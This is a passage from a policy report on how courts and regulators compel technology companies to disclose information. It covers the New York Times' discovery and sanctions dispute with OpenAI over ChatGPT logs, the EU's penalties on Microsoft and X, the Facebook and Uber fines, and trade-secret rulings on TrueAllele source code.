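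OpenAI then refused to hand over the whole sample. It wanted to search the conversations itself and give the publishers only the relevant ones. Wang rejected this in November and ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million.

OpenAI (2025) appealed to Stein, arguing that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. In an updated brief, it called the scale of the disclosure "irreconcilable" with the rule that discovery must be proportionate. The publishers had pointed out that Anthropic agreed to produce five million records in a lawsuit by music publishers. OpenAI answered that each of Anthropic's records was a single prompt and reply, whereas its own sample contained whole conversations, with up to 80 million such pairs, according to *OpenAI slams court order*. This difference affects privacy because a long conversation can identify someone even after a tool has removed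 their name.

Even if 99.99% of the 20 million conversations are irrelevant, the remaining 2,000 could be a lot of evidence. The irrelevant conversations are also useful, because OpenAI had publicly called ChatGPT's repetition of articles "a rare bug", and checking how rare it is requires counting the conversations in which it didn't happen.

News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy concern "simply a pretext". Wang accepted that the concern was sincere, but she thought the limited sample, the removal of personal details and the existing protective order addressed it. She also asked why OpenAI had spent time and money removing personal details from all 20 million conversations if it never intended to produce them. Either OpenAI had changed its mind or it had done the work for some other reason, perhaps as a discovery tactic, and she wrote that neither boded well for the company.

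Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026, finding that she had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). He also noted that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome form of discovery (Data Privacy and Security Insider, *When Chats Become Evidence*, 2026). Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, had told Bloomberg Law that OpenAI's resistance was reasonable as public relations but not as a legal response (*OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*). Sag later filed a brief supporting OpenAI's position on fair use, which suggests he is not hostile to the company.

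OpenAI had delivered a first version of the sample on 15 December, but an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions in it, about 950 per conversation. OpenAI had added extra layers of redaction to the tool. At a hearing in January, Wang called the number "mind boggling" and the data "unusable". OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers say that this version still hid some of their names and web addresses, which are obvious search terms for them.

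In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations and parts of its president's journal (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). The conversations dated from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating copyrighted text. Logs from after that change could make the earlier copying look rarer than it was.

### The sanctions motion of July 2026

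Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee, had given the court five sworn statements about what the company could search. When the publishers' lawyers questioned him in January 2026, he was poorly prepared and OpenAI's lawyers objected repeatedly. Wang found that the objections and his resulting answers had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning, and she ordered him to testify again.

The publishers say that his second session, on 8 April, revealed tools whose existence OpenAI had denied for two years. On 9 July they asked the court to penalise the company. They allege that OpenAI had a programme called Project Giraffe, which built tools to find their articles in training data and to measure how often ChatGPT repeated them. They also allege that by June 2023, six months before the Times sued, OpenAI had collected 78 million conversations with personal details already removed. But in August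 2025, Monaco told the court that 20 million conversations was far more than he had ever processed with the tool OpenAI planned to use.

Such statements could be misleading without being false. Monaco was describing one tool, and OpenAI may have used another for the 78 million. A company that can search 80 million conversations also can't necessarily search tens of billions. The publishers dismiss such readings as "semantic gamesmanship", because they would have asked for the smaller collection if they had known about it. Outsiders can't settle the matter because the public version of the motion redacts much of Monaco's testimony.

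The publishers also allege that OpenAI destroyed evidence. According to them, it deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued and made tens of billions more unsearchable by compressing them on at least 24 occasions. They say the deletions continued after Wang's preservation order, so OpenAI had to replace more than a million conversations in the agreed sample. It replaced another 731,402 because of a processing error. The publishers argue that these substitutions left the sample with too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up live news articles. Wang said in February that whether OpenAI had obeyed her order was an "ongoing issue", but she has not announced a finding.

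OpenAI denies the accusations. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, called them "blatantly false" and said the publishers were invading the privacy of uninvolved people as their case weakened, according to Associated Press' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). In August the company told the court that the publishers wanted to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case, MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) reports. OpenAI said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on one of the largest productions of evidence in American history. It also called the disputed conduct routine in hard-fought cases, according to *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026).

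In May 2026, OpenAI told the publishers that the collection of 78 million conversations had been available since April 2025 on the machine for inspecting training data. If correct, this weakens the charge of concealment. The publishers reply that OpenAI's account makes no sense, because it spent months opposing their request for the same collection on privacy grounds. OpenAI may have made a mistake, but a file is of little use to an investigator if neither side knows it is there.

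OpenAI in turn accuses the Times of secretly deleting evidence of how its staff used OpenAI's models, and the publishers' lawyers of failing to disclose that they had funded a key study. According to OpenAI, the court granted its motion about the study in October 2026 and the publishers withdrew the study.

Wang had put off an earlier request for sanctions in March. After the July motion, she told both sides to propose a schedule for their briefs, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026). No ruling on the motion had appeared by early December. The main case is also undecided. Rijo (2026) reported in November, in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, that the publishers were waiting for a ruling on whether the case needs a trial.

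### What other lawsuits have obtained

Authors who sued Anthropic obtained evidence about its training data. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup relied on that evidence to find that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion. In the music publishers' case, Anthropic handed over the five million prompts and replies by agreement, so the case doesn't show how a court would treat a developer that objected.

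Authors who sued Meta got internal messages in which employees discussed downloading books from a pirate library. Meta asked the court to keep parts of this evidence from the public. Judge Vince Chhabria called the request preposterous and said it was meant to avoid bad publicity rather than protect business secrets.

The US Justice Department obtained Google's internal figures on how many people used its chatbot Gemini, and the figures came out in an antitrust trial about the company's search engine. Developers also demand evidence from each other. In February 2026, OpenAI asked a Texas court to compel X Corp. and xAI to produce material in their lawsuit against OpenAI and Apple (OpenAI, 2026).

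Copyright plaintiffs have little need for a frontier model's weights, since they can usually use the training data and the model's answers to prove copying. The authors suing Meta could download the published weights of its Llama models. A safety auditor who needs an unreleased model's weights therefore can't cite any of these cases as precedent.

Plaintiffs suing over harm to chatbot users are more likely to obtain safety records, because they have to show what the company knew about the danger. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before a trial could make their internal records public. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025 and accused it of compressing the safety testing of its GPT-4o model into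 a week. They made that claim before they could demand OpenAI's documents, so it isn't evidence of what courts can obtain.

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came somewhat closer. In a deposition, OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, described a 52-page memo he had written for the board, in which he accused Sam Altman of a pattern of lying. The memo bears on whether the board could trust what it was told about safety, but it contains no test results.

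Plaintiffs in any of these cases may have read safety documents under a protective order that bars them from saying so. Such an order would also bar them from warning the public or a regulator about what they found, unless a judge changed it.

### The sanctions on Meta and Google

In 2018 Facebook users sued the company for sharing their data with outsiders, including the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Facebook, now part of Meta, spent years resisting demands for the data it held on the plaintiffs. It also withheld records of its own investigation into apps that had misused data. In February 2023 Judge Chhabria ordered Meta and its law firm, Gibson Dunn, to pay about $925,000 for delay and misdirection. He called the sum loose change for the company. Meta had agreed to settle the case for $725 million two months earlier, so the penalty came too late to help the users get evidence.

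In 2020, Chrome users sued Google for collecting data about them while they browsed in Incognito, the browser's private mode. They needed to know whether Google could identify private browsing in its records. Google failed to disclose that some of its logs contained fields built to detect Incognito use, including one named "maybe_chrome_incognito". In May 2022, Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen found that Google had broken her orders. She ruled that the jury could hear about the concealment, and later ordered Google to pay about $972,000 in legal costs. The case settled before trial.

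The Google case and the publishers' allegations against OpenAI both concern what a company could find in its own logs. Van Keulen made a finding against Google, but OpenAI's conduct is still in dispute.

### Forms of delay

Companies can also delay disclosure by overusing legal privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers about legal advice so that clients can speak candidly. Copying a lawyer on an ordinary business message doesn't make it privileged, but the other side has to challenge a privilege claim without seeing the documents.

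In November 2025, in the authors' part of the OpenAI litigation, Wang ordered the company to produce messages, including some involving lawyers, about why it had deleted two datasets of pirated books. OpenAI had said it deleted the datasets because they were not in use, then repeatedly changed its position on whether that reason was privileged. The company said it would appeal.

A month later Wang (2025) partly granted the publishers' complaint that OpenAI had withheld or redacted too many of its employees' texts and social media messages. Wang rejected OpenAI's complaint that the Daily News hadn't searched its own staff's messages properly. The table shows what judges have and haven't decided about each form of delay.

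| Form of delay | Example | What judges have decided |
|---|---|---|
| Denying that material exists | Google's fields for detecting private browsing | Google broke court orders |
| | OpenAI's tools for searching logs and training data | No ruling |
| Disputing scope | OpenAI's objection to producing 20 million conversations | Two judges rejected the objection, but OpenAI was entitled to make it |
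| Overclaiming privilege | OpenAI's messages about deleted book datasets | Wang ordered production |
| Producing unusable files | 19 billion redactions | Wang called the data unusable but has not imposed a penalty |
| Deleting | OpenAI's chat logs | No ruling |

Disputing scope is the hardest of these to prevent, because it is often justified. The publishers reduced their request from 1.4 billion conversations to 20 million partly because OpenAI objected, which benefited its users. Denying that material exists is the most damaging, because everyone else then proceeds as if it doesn't. If the publishers are right about Project Giraffe, Wang and both sides spent more than eight months designing a sample when a usable collection already existed.

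### What a judge can do about delay

The mildest remedy is an order to pay expenses. When a company disobeys a discovery order, Rule 37 requires the judge to make the company, its lawyers or both pay the expenses caused by the disobedience, unless they had a good reason. This compensates the other side for motions and wasted travel, but it doesn't produce the missing evidence.

A judge can also penalise a company by limiting the evidence it can rely on or treating disputed facts as proved. The publishers want Wang to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample of 20 million, and to treat it as proved that ChatGPT's logs contained "substantial and systematic" use and repetition of their articles. In New York's federal courts, judges considering such a penalty look at whether the company acted wilfully, whether a milder penalty would work, how long the company disobeyed and whether it had been warned.

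The harshest remedy is a default judgment, in which a defendant loses without a trial on whether it is liable. Judges rarely impose one because they prefer to decide cases on their merits. A Connecticut judge did so in 2021 against the broadcaster Alex Jones, who had repeatedly failed to hand over evidence to the families of children murdered at Sandy Hook Elementary School. A jury then decided only how much he owed, and awarded $965 million.

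Deleted data falls under a separate part of Rule 37, which sets conditions for spoliation. The company must have had a duty to keep the data, which usually begins when it can foresee a lawsuit. It must have lost the data because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep it, and the data must be impossible to restore or replace from another source. If the loss harmed the other side, the judge can order only what is necessary to repair that harm.

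Severe penalties require proof that the company intended to keep the evidence from the other side. Carelessness isn't enough, even if it destroyed something important. If intent is proven, the judge can presume that the lost data was unfavourable to the company (an adverse inference), tell the jury to do so, or enter a default judgment. The publishers cite a 2025 appeals court decision, Hoffer v. Tellone, under which they only have to show that intent is more likely than not.

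The publishers would have difficulty meeting these conditions for the compressed logs, because those logs still exist and OpenAI has estimated the cost of retrieving and decompressing some of them. Their case is stronger for conversations that OpenAI deleted after 13 May 2025, because Wang's order had removed any doubt about the duty to keep them. OpenAI can still argue that the billions of conversations it retained are an adequate replacement.

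### Penalties compared with the stakes

The $925,000 sanction on Meta and its lawyers was about 0.13% of the $725 million settlement. Google's $972,000 sanction was about 0.02% of the $5 billion or more that Chrome users had demanded. That demand was probably inflated, as opening demands often are, but the sanction would be small even compared with a much lower demand.

The publishers haven't said how much they want OpenAI to repay. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that the Times has spent more than $28 million on its lawsuits against AI companies. That total includes a separate case against the AI search company Perplexity, so any award to the Times for OpenAI's alleged misconduct would be much smaller.

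OpenAI could lose far more in the main case. Rijo reports that the publishers are suing over 10.8 million works. US copyright law normally sets minimum statutory damages of $750 per infringed work, which would come to $8.1 billion. Even the Times's entire $28 million would be about 0.35% of that. The total could be much lower, because only works registered in time qualify for statutory damages and a court might count a whole newspaper issue as one work.

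Delay can also earn a developer more than it costs. If OpenAI eventually had to pay $8.1 billion, keeping that money for another year at 5% interest would earn it about $405 million, more than 14 times what the Times has spent. A judge could offset some of that gain by adding interest to the damages. Costs alone are therefore unlikely to deter a large developer, whereas losing the right to use evidence or dispute a central fact could decide the case.

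## Do regulators' fines make large technology firms disclose?

Regulators have imposed far larger penalties for withholding information than courts imposed on Meta and Google. Microsoft paid more than €1.1 billion for disobeying a European disclosure order. Its competitors got the information, but only after three years and seven months, and Microsoft did not fully comply until it had also lost in court. Later fines against X, Facebook and Uber were much smaller, and their effect is less clear.

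### Microsoft's interface documents

In the late 1990s, most office computers ran Windows. Offices also needed servers, the shared machines that store files, run printers and check passwords, and these had to exchange messages with Windows in a precise format. In 1998 the server maker Sun Microsystems asked Microsoft for the rules for these messages. Microsoft refused, and Sun complained to the European Commission.

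On 24 March 2004 the Commission found that Microsoft had abused its dominant position. It fined the company €497 million and gave it 120 days to disclose communication specifications to anyone who wanted to build competing servers. The order did not cover source code, as the EU's Court of First Instance (2007) later noted. A specification describes which messages a program must send and what the replies mean, so a competitor can write its own program without seeing Microsoft's code.

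Nine days after the order, Sun settled its disputes with Microsoft for nearly $2 billion, so the Commission lost the help of a company that could have tested whether the documents worked. Smaller developers still supported the case, including the team behind Samba, free software that lets other servers work with Windows.

Microsoft asked the court to suspend the order, and the Commission held off enforcing it until the court refused in December 2004. The company then delivered its documentation in stages. By early 2006 it said it had written more than 12,000 pages, and it offered licensees 500 hours of technical help.

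The documents were long but apparently unusable. The Commission had appointed the British computer scientist Neil Barrett as monitor, from a list of candidates that Microsoft drew up. Barrett reported in December 2005 that a programming team could build nothing from the documentation, which he called "totally unfit at this stage for its intended purpose". Microsoft replied that the Commission had never explained clearly what it wanted. Complete documentation is hard to define in advance, but there is a fairly objective test of whether it is usable, which is to have a competent programmer try to work from it.

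In January 2006 Microsoft offered to license some of its source code as well. This sounded more generous than the order required, but competitors would have had to work out the rules from a vast amount of code, and Microsoft could later have accused them of copying it. Microsoft also used section 1782, the law on evidence for foreign cases, to ask courts in California, Massachusetts and New York to make its rivals hand over their correspondence with the Commission and Barrett. All three refused.

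In November 2005 the Commission threatened Microsoft with a periodic penalty of up to €2 million a day. In July 2006 it charged the company €1.5 million for each of the 187 days from 16 December 2005 to 20 June 2006, a total of €280.5 million, and raised the maximum for later days to €3 million. Microsoft, which said it had 300 people working on the documents, delivered a full revision by November 2006.

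Microsoft and the Commission then disagreed over price. Microsoft wanted 2.98% of a licensee's product revenue for the information alone, and 3.87% for a licence to its patents. The Commission objected in March 2007 that most of the unpatented material contained little innovation, so competitors would mainly be paying for compatibility with Windows. In May Microsoft cut the price of the information to 0.5%, but only for sales in Europe.

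On 17 September 2007 the Court of First Instance upheld the Commission's order and the original fine. On 22 October Microsoft offered the information for a flat fee of €10,000, with an optional worldwide patent licence at 0.4% of revenue. The flat fee mattered most to developers of free software, who have no sales revenue to pay a percentage of. That December a foundation paid the €10,000 and obtained the documents for the Samba team.

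The Commission still penalised Microsoft for the earlier prices, imposing €899 million in February 2008 (European Commission, *Commission imposes €899 million penalty on Microsoft for non-compliance*, 2008). This came to about €1.84 million a day over the 488 days the penalty covered. In 2012 the EU's General Court, formerly the Court of First Instance, cut the total to €860 million because a 2005 Commission letter had let Microsoft keep some restrictions on open-source developers until the 2007 judgment.

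### Did the fines or the judgment move Microsoft?

The daily penalty probably led Microsoft to improve the documents. Barrett found them unusable just as the penalty began, and Microsoft rewrote them while it was accumulating. The Commission's next penalty concerned only the price, which suggests that the documents had become acceptable. But Microsoft was also revising similar documents for the American authorities in 2006, so it might have done much of the work anyway.

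The judgment seems to have mattered more for the price. Microsoft first cut its price after the Commission's formal objections, four months before it lost in court, so the threat of another penalty had some effect on its own. But it kept its higher rates outside Europe until five weeks after the judgment. The €899 million fine can't have caused that final concession, because the Commission set the amount four months later, and in October 2007 Microsoft knew only that each further day could cost it up to €3 million.

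The fines and the judgment also reinforced each other. While its appeal was undecided, Microsoft could hope to cancel the order and recover its money. If it saw a 50% chance of winning, a €3 million daily penalty had an expected cost of €1.5 million a day. After it lost, the expected cost was close to the full amount. A company with a plausible appeal therefore has good reason to resist even a large fine, and courts can make regulators' fines more effective by deciding appeals quickly.

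The penalty was mild relative to Microsoft's total revenue. The €1.5 million a day was about 1.6% of the company's daily revenue, while the law allowed 5%. The penalty looks more serious relative to the business that the secrecy protected. Microsoft's server division had revenue of about $11 billion in the year to June 2007, and €1.84 million a day was roughly 8% of the division's daily revenue. An AI developer might similarly weigh a fine against what it earns from the model under investigation.

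The order eventually succeeded, but it couldn't undo the delay. Competitors got affordable documents nine years after Sun first asked for them, and customers had spent those years buying servers they knew would work with Windows.

### Why the court removed the monitor

Microsoft won one part of its 2007 case when the court annulled the Commission's provision for a monitoring trustee with access to Microsoft's information, premises, employees and source code. The trustee could act on his own initiative or at a competitor's request, his appointment had no end date, and Microsoft had to pay him.

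The Court of First Instance accepted that the Commission may hire an outside expert and show that expert whatever it has obtained with its own powers. But Barrett could demand access independently of the Commission, and EU competition law gave investigative powers only to the Commission, which couldn't delegate them. The court also found no provision that let the Commission charge a company for monitoring it.

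The European Commission repaid Microsoft and, from the day of the judgment, funded the monitor from the EU budget. It abolished the post in its *Commission Decision of 4.3.2009 on the deletion of Article 7* (2009), saying that experts on occasional contracts could provide "a similar quality of technical advice". That may well be true of advice on a specific document, but an expert hired to answer a question is less likely than a permanent monitor to notice a problem nobody has asked about.

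The court objected to the lack of a legal basis and didn't find that monitors are unfair or ineffective. A legislature can supply that basis by writing the monitor's powers and funding into a statute. The AI Act's independent experts avoid the problem because the Commission appoints them for an evaluation it has itself ordered. A company can also agree to a monitor in a settlement.

### The committees at Microsoft and Google

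Microsoft had already accepted such an arrangement in the United States. Its 2002 settlement with the Justice Department and several states required it to license the rules Windows uses to communicate with servers. The settlement also created a technical committee of three software experts. Microsoft chose one, the authorities chose another, and those two picked the third. The committee could work at Microsoft's headquarters, read its source code and interview its employees, and Microsoft paid the costs. The European court later rejected much the same powers, but Microsoft had consented to the American terms and a judge had approved them.

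The settlement required the committee to report to the authorities in confidence and barred it from commenting in public or testifying about Microsoft's compliance. Nobody could use its reports as evidence in enforcement proceedings. These limits probably made employees more willing to talk, but they also meant the authorities had to prove the committee's findings by other means before punishing Microsoft for them. Amodei's proposal to put evaluators inside AI labs would raise the same question of what they may report and to whom.

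Microsoft was slow to comply even with experts inside the company. The committee's engineers tested the documents and reported hundreds of errors, and in 2006 Microsoft agreed to rewrite them. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly had planned to end her supervision in November 2007, but she extended parts of it to 2009 and then to May 2011, largely because the documents were still not good enough. But the committee could tell Microsoft and the judge exactly what was missing. In Europe, the Commission needed Barrett to do this before it could justify a daily penalty.

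Google now faces a similar arrangement. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta ordered the company to share parts of its search index and some data about users' searches with qualified competitors, after finding that it had illegally maintained a monopoly. His judgment includes a technical committee to help set the privacy and security conditions. This task is harder than checking Microsoft's documents because the material contains information about the public as well as Google. Google appealed in January 2026, so it is too early to say whether the committee will speed up disclosure or become another forum for disputes about it.

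### X and researchers' access to data

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to let eligible researchers study their public data, which can be used, for instance, to trace how a false story spreads before an election. X, formerly Twitter, ended most free access in 2023. It charged at least $42,000 a month for large-scale access, a price that could by itself amount to a refusal, as with Microsoft's documents.

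The European Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and published preliminary findings in July 2024. On 5 December 2025 it fined the company €120 million, the first fine under the Digital Services Act. The Commission's *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) lists three breaches: X's blue checkmark misled users about who had been verified, its public archive of advertisements lacked important information, and its terms barred eligible researchers from collecting public data independently.

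Elon Musk, who owns X, denounced the fine, and X appealed it in February 2026. But by July X had changed its blue checkmark to describe users as "premium" instead of "verified", according to BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026).

X had 90 working days to propose a plan for advertising and researcher access. The Board for Digital Services, made up of national regulators, then had a month to give its opinion. The Board's deadline moved to mid-June after discussions between X and the Commission (Brandstätter, 2026, *X sees delay to deadline for EU regulators' opinion*). The Commission accepted the plan in mid-July and gave X another six months to carry it out.

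Under the plan, X will give eligible researchers free access to public data, process their applications faster and stop banning them from scraping (automatically collecting data from web pages). According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), the Board found the plan insufficient, mainly because of its provisions for an outside audit. The Commission responded by clarifying several points that X must consider. X must also follow any recommendations the auditor makes.

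The Board had reason to worry about the audit. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reviewed all nineteen reports from the first round of DSA audits and found that the auditors had mostly checked procedures, such as whether a platform had documented its risk assessment. Such an audit could confirm that X has an application form and a deadline for answering applications. To find out whether access works, an auditor would have to follow real applications and compare the data researchers receive with what appears on the site. The first auditors were not always lenient, though. They gave X negative opinions, which no other provider received.

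X therefore has until mid-January 2027 to implement the plan, more than thirteen months after the decision and three years after the case began. The Commission can impose periodic penalties if X doesn't comply. That threat may explain the plan better than the fine does, since X is trying to recover the fine.

The United States government wants the court to cancel the fine. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) argues that the Commission exceeded its jurisdiction and ignored the legal separation between companies. According to the department, the Commission based the fine on either the combined sales of everything Musk ultimately controls, treated as one business, or the sales of X Holdings alone. BNN Bloomberg's *EU says ‘ready to defend’ X fine* (2026) quotes Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, calling the case "very solid".

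Ownership could matter for AI developers too. X doesn't publish its accounts, but outsiders estimate its revenue at $2.5 billion to $3 billion a year, so the fine is about 5% of that. It would be a far smaller share of the combined revenue of Musk's companies. If regulators may count only the revenue of the subsidiary that runs a service, a group could lower its maximum fine by putting its riskiest product in a company with little revenue.

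Fining an American company also carries a political risk. President Trump called the fine censorship. A few weeks later, the State Department announced sanctions on five people, including former EU commissioner Thierry Breton, BSS reported. A regulator that expects retaliation may prefer a negotiated plan even if the law permits a larger penalty.

In July 2025 the Commission adopted rules that give researchers a separate right to the largest platforms' internal data if a national regulator approves them, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms*. This is closer to audit access than public data is, because internal data can show what a platform knows and users don't.

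The Commission has been less open with information it already holds, so a company can satisfy a regulator's demand without the public learning anything. When a journalist asked for X's 2023 risk assessment, the Commission refused even to consider releasing parts of it, citing its own investigation, a pending audit and X's commercial interests. The European Ombudswoman criticised this refusal, according to Digital Watch's *European Ombudsman criticises Commission over X risk report access*.

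### Demands from Paris and Berlin

French prosecutors have tried to investigate suspected manipulation of X's recommendation algorithm, which chooses the posts each user sees. They sent X a judicial request on 19 July 2025, ThePrint reported. X refused, saying it had a legal right to do so.

The two sides disagreed about what the request covered. According to Shepparton News, X said the prosecutors wanted the algorithm and real-time data about every post, for analysis by two researchers who had shown "open hostility towards X". According to FBC News' *Paris prosecutors* (2025), the prosecutors said they had asked for information about the algorithm but not for private data. A biased expert could misread ambiguous evidence, so X's objection to the researchers was a reason to appoint different experts or add a third, but it wasn't a reason to withhold the algorithm from everyone.

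French police then searched X's Paris office with Europol on 3 February 2026 as part of the prosecutors' criminal investigation, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). By then the case also covered Holocaust denial and sexualised images produced by Grok, the chatbot on X. Musk ignored a summons to answer questions on 20 April, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk Snubs French in Case Over Grok Sexual Images, AFP Says* (2026) reported.

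In May, investigating judges took over the case. The prosecutors asked them to place Musk, X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, which would make them official suspects. If they don't appear, the judges can issue a warrant with the same effect, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (Noude, 2026) reports that Johanna Brousse, who heads the prosecutors' cybercrime section, was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation in August.

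Nothing public suggests that the prosecutors have obtained the algorithm. A search lets police take what is in an office without the company's help, but a foreign subsidiary's office may hold little of the code or data. X published some code for its recommendation system in January 2026, but that code can't by itself show how the system ranked posts a year earlier, which was the subject of the original suspicion.

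In Germany, researchers have gone to court themselves. On 6 February 2025, a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a group that studies elections, access to public data until just after the federal election on 23 February. X accused the judge of bias, and the election took place before the dispute was over. A year later, Berlin's higher regional court ruled for the group in a case about data on Hungary's April 2026 election.

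A researcher who can sue doesn't have to wait for the Commission, which took two years to reach a decision on X. The Berlin court issued its first order within days. But such an order is much less useful if the company delays until the election is over. An AI developer could likewise delay until it has released a model that an auditor wanted to test beforehand.

### Two fines for withholding information

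Facebook bought Giphy, a library of short animated images, in May 2020. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Facebook to run the two businesses separately while it examined the purchase, and to report regularly that it was doing so. Facebook left much of its own business out of these reports, arguing that the order covered parts of the company that had nothing to do with Giphy.

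Facebook asked the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to exempt parts of its business from a CMA order, but didn't give the regulator the information it needed to decide. A tribunal and the Court of Appeal both ruled against the company. In October 2021 the CMA fined it £50 million for incomplete compliance reports and another £500,000 for changing its chief compliance officer without permission.

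The £50.5 million fine was about 0.08% of Facebook's 2020 revenue but more than a sixth of the $400 million it reportedly paid for Giphy. The fine was a fixed sum for past conduct, so the pressure on Facebook did not increase with each further day it withheld information. Facebook lost more when the CMA used its power over the purchase to make it sell Giphy, which went for only $53 million in 2023.

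Uber had a better reason for refusing to disclose information. In December 2019 it reported nearly 6,000 sexual assaults connected with its American rides over two years. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses ride services, wanted details of the incidents, including the names and contact details of witnesses. Uber replied that handing these over would violate victims' privacy and could harm them again. RAINN, an organisation that supports survivors, also objected.

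In December 2020 a judge at the California commission fined Uber $59 million and threatened to suspend its licence. A year later the commission approved a settlement of about $9 million. Most of that money was for victims' services and safety work, and only $150,000 was a penalty. Uber agreed to give the commission information about the assaults with codes in place of names, and survivors could decide whether the commission could contact them.

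The settlement was probably better than the original order because it let the commission study patterns in the assaults without exposing the victims. The reduction still makes the regulator look weak. The commission could have proposed coded records at the start and saved most of two years.

### Comparing the cases

The shares below compare each penalty with the company's yearly revenue around the time of the decision. X's share is an estimate.

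| Case | What the authority demanded | Days from order to compliance | Penalty | Share of revenue | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, EU | Usable interface documents at a reasonable price | 1,307 | €280.5 million, then €860 million | 0.8%, then about 2% | Competitors got the documents |
| Microsoft, US | Similar documents | About 3,100 to the end of supervision | None | None | Microsoft rewrote the documents |
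| X, EU | Researchers' access and a better archive of advertisements | 365 by 5 December 2026, unfinished | €120 million | About 5% | Plan accepted, audit still to come |
| X, Paris | Information about its algorithm | 504 by 5 December 2026, not met | None | None | Criminal investigation continues |
| Facebook, UK | Full reports on keeping Giphy separate | Unclear, fined after 498 | £50.5 million | 0.08% | Facebook later had to sell Giphy |
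| Uber, California | Details of sexual assaults | About 700 to the settlement | $59 million, settled for about $9 million | 0.5%, then 0.08% | Coded records without names |

Six cases can't show how large a fine has to be to make a company disclose. These cases are famous because the companies resisted, so the table leaves out every company that answered the first letter to avoid a penalty. If fines work mainly as a threat, the table leaves out their successes. The cases also differ in what the authorities wanted, how good the companies' objections were and which other powers the authorities had. X paid the largest share of its revenue and has not finished complying, but nobody can tell what it would have done without a fine.

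Microsoft's competitors got documents they could use, which shows that a very large company does not always treat penalties as a cost of doing business. But a penalty of hundreds of millions is not always enough by itself, since Microsoft held out on price for more than a year after the first one. In both Microsoft cases, progress also depended on experts who could explain why a delivery was inadequate.

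An AI developer may need less time to comply than the 1,307 days Microsoft took. Microsoft had to write much of its documentation, whereas a developer could copy existing test results and logs in days. But delay could matter more for AI, because a model may be obsolete within a year, while a specification for Windows stayed useful for many years.

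## Does trade secrecy excuse a company from disclosing?

Trade secrecy rarely excuses a company from disclosing, but it often determines who sees the material and where. In Federal Open Market Committee v. Merrill (1979), the US Supreme Court noted that trade secrets have no absolute privilege and that judges seldom forbid disclosure entirely. Judges usually limit disclosure to the other side's lawyers and experts. They have kept some source code closed, however, and their reasons could also apply to an AI developer's internals.

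### How judges weigh secrecy against need

The company first has to show that the information is secret and that disclosure would cause harm. The other side then has to show that the information is relevant and that they need it. The judge weighs that need against the harm that disclosure would still cause under a protective order.

California's courts set a fairly strict standard for showing that a trade secret is needed. In *The People v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2015), the California Court of Appeal required whoever wants the secret to make a "prima facie, particularized showing" that it is necessary, not merely useful, to prove or answer a material point in the case. That means offering specific evidence that would be enough if the company didn't rebut it. The company must then explain why a protective order wouldn't be good enough.

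A company generally can't refuse a federal agency's subpoena just because the answer contains trade secrets. A separate law makes it a crime for federal officials to reveal such secrets without authorisation. The balancing test therefore matters most to private plaintiffs and criminal defendants.

### Opposite rulings on the same DNA program

Police often find DNA from several people on a gun or clothing. TrueAllele, a program made by Cybergenetics, estimates how much more likely such a mixture is if a suspect contributed to it than if an unrelated person did. Defence lawyers have repeatedly asked to examine its 170,000 lines of source code. TrueAllele's lead developer, Mark Perlin, reported in 2019 that he had shown the code to only one other person (Murphy, 2024).

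Prosecutors in California charged Martell Chubbs with the 1977 murder of a 17-year-old. One laboratory calculated that about one in 10,000 African Americans would share the DNA profile from the scene. TrueAllele calculated that the match was 1.62 quintillion times more probable than a coincidence, which is about 160 trillion times stronger than the laboratory's result. Chubbs's lawyer said the DNA was the only evidence against him, and the trial judge ordered Perlin to produce the code. Perlin brought an encrypted copy to court in August 2014, but the prosecution wouldn't hand it over, so the judge excluded TrueAllele's results.

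The California Court of Appeal overturned the disclosure order. Chubbs's expert had sworn that reading the code was the only satisfactory way to check the analysis, but he hadn't explained what he would look for or how the code would help him find it. Perlin had explained in detail why nobody needed the code, and the defence already had TrueAllele's manuals, patent documents and published studies. Chubbs's lawyer offered a second expert's declaration on appeal, but the judges refused to consider it because the trial judge had never seen it.

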